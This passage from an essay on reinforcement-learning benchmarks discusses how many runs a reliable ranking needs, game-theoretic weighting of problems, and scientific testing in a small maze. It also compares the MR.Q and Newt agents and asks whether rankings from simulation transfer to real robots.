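MR.Q already predicts latent states and rewards, so researchers could add a planner to build the missing version, though planning might require more accurate predictions than MR.Q makes now. All four versions would need the same demonstrations, tuning effort and number of steps.

A separate experiment by Obando-Ceron and colleagues provides cleaner evidence about prediction. They added predictive training to PPO on two single tasks, the half-cheetah and a humanoid, and tested four network sizes. The version with predictions did better at every size, while ordinary PPO gained little or nothing from larger networks. Neither version used planning, so planning can't explain the improvement. The experiment supports the claim that predicting helps an agent learn useful features, but it covers only two tasks and a different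 algorithm.

The change of budget leaves the long-term ranking unknown. Newt improved considerably between 20 million and 100 million steps, but no MR.Q run went beyond 50 million. MR.Q might keep its early lead, level off sooner, or improve even more than Newt. Running both agents on all 200 tasks for 100 million steps, and publishing scores throughout, would show which agent finishes ahead and whether the order changes during training.

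### What a reliable ranking costs

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous rankings often take too much computation to be practical. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small, classic problems, repeating each combination about 334,000 times, for a total of more than 37 million runs. This gave them a very good estimate of each algorithm's true performance. They then sampled from these runs to simulate studies with 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true values.

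When all problems were weighted equally, the intervals were unreliable in small studies, and Jordan and colleagues advise against trusting them with fewer than 100 runs per combination. Even with 100 runs, the average interval was about 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, too wide to separate algorithms with similar scores. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

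This result is much more pessimistic than that of Agarwal and colleagues, whose intervals were about right with ten runs per game. One reason for the difference is that Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time. Their average also included the lowest scores, which the interquartile mean leaves out. A researcher who only needs to know whether one agent is far better than another can use fewer runs.

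They also tested a stricter way of weighting the problems, which prevents an algorithm from coming first just because the weights happen to suit it. It treats the comparison as a game between two players:

max over p, min over q, of Σ pᵢ qⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of algorithm i on problem j. One player chooses the weights p on the algorithms to make the total high, and the other chooses the weights q on the problems to make it low. In this invented example, there are two agents and two domains:

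| Agent | Robot arms | Games | Average, equal weights | Average, weights from the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With equal weights, A is ahead. The second player's best choice is a weight of 4/9 on robot arms and 5/9 on games, which produces a tie, so A's lead depended on the weights. In the experiments, Jordan and colleagues also let the second player choose the reference algorithms for normalising the scores. This made rankings harder to manipulate but widened the average interval to about 0.18 with 100 runs, because the weights had to be estimated from noisy scores.

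A standard of 100 runs per agent would be hard to meet on MMBench. Running Newt 100 times on two RTX 5090s would take 460 days, and a competing agent would need another 100 runs. The standard comes from small problems, so it may be too strict or too lenient for MMBench. Even so, the five seeds in the MR.Q comparison are few for judging leads of 5–8%.

### Testing explanations instead of ranking agents

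Benchmarks also don't show why an agent did well. Jordan and colleagues surveyed 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022 and found that 91% ranked algorithms by performance, while 35% included an experiment on how an algorithm works. They call such experiments scientific testing and want them to become a primary form of evidence.

Their own example is a small maze with four rooms. A goal 10 steps from the start is worth 5 points, and one 17 steps from the start is worth 10. The maze is small enough for a computer to calculate the best possible value of every position, given the small amount of random exploration that the agents have to keep. Researchers can therefore measure how far the best agent is from the optimum, which nobody knows on a large benchmark.

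They compared two ways of encouraging an agent to explore. One adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions:

bonus = β / √n

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that position. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one try and 0.1 after 100. The other method starts some episodes in positions the agent has rarely visited.

Over 100 runs, changing the starting positions was especially good at improving decisions throughout the maze, including in places the agent would seldom reach from the normal start. But none of the methods came close to the optimal values everywhere. A table of returns would not have shown this, because the return depends mostly on the positions an agent visits. A result from a four-room maze may not apply to a humanoid or to an agent with a neural network.

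When researchers can do only one full training run of a large system, Jordan and colleagues suggest saving the agent partway through, changing one component, training briefly, and then returning to the saved version to try another change. With Newt, for instance, researchers could switch off the planner at several points during training. This would show when planning begins to help, but not how much that timing varies between seeds.

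### The argument about broad benchmarks

Castro recommends paying less attention to overall averages, which can hide where a method improved, and more to individual games. This is harder with large benchmarks. If researchers compared two equally good agents on 200 tasks, using the usual 5% significance threshold for each, they would expect about ten false differences and could invent a plausible explanation for them. They can reduce this risk by stating in advance which kinds of task they expect to improve, or by testing a pattern again with new seeds. Both MMBench papers include learning curves for every task, so other researchers can look for patterns without training anything.

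Some of the evidence against rankings also supports using many tasks. Jordan and colleagues found that adding environments reduced the uncertainty about which algorithm was best. This benefit may be smaller for a generalist, whose scores all come from the same training run, but a broad suite also makes it harder to choose only favourable tasks. Reporting either task alone would have been misleading in Henderson and colleagues' experiments, where DDPG scored about 5,000 and TRPO about 1,250 on the half-cheetah, but DDPG scored 31 and TRPO 214 on a swimming task.

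Hansen and colleagues offer another argument for breadth. Testing one agent on a few tasks can't show whether it can learn hundreds, and problems such as interference may appear only at that scale. Newt, for example, had difficulties with Atari that a test in a four-room maze would not have revealed.

The two sides partly agree. Castro also wants benchmarks to be diverse, and objects mainly to reducing their results to one number. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks as a check that an idea works outside a small, controlled experiment. One possible compromise is a smaller selection of tasks that predicts the full result, like the five-game and ten-game versions of Atari that Castro describes. These need less computing, but they are designed to predict an average, so they are less useful for finding an agent's particular weaknesses.

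A broad benchmark is most useful for exposing failures and testing whether an explanation holds across many kinds of task. It is much less suited to ranking agents whose scores are close. For MR.Q and Newt, the missing experiment with planning would be more informative than a more precise measurement of their average scores.

### Rankings on real robots

A ranking that every laboratory can reproduce in simulation may not hold on real robots. Simulators simplify friction, delays and sensor noise, and an agent can learn to depend on these simplifications. The real-robot trials of URMAv2 and QWM showed that some policies trained in simulation also work on hardware, but they didn't test whether competing methods rank in the same order on hardware as in simulation.

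To test whether a simulated ranking holds in the real world, researchers would need to run the same agents on matching simulated and real tasks, then count how many pairs of agents come out in the same order. For example, if four agents rank A, B, C, D in simulation and B, A, C, D on the real tasks, five of the six pairs agree. Whether the disagreement matters depends on the number of trials, since a difference between 6 and 5 successes out of 10 could easily be chance. The result would apply only to the robots and tasks tested. Most of MMBench's domains could not be tested this way, because nobody can build a real version of an Atari game or a cartoon-like walker that moves in two dimensions.
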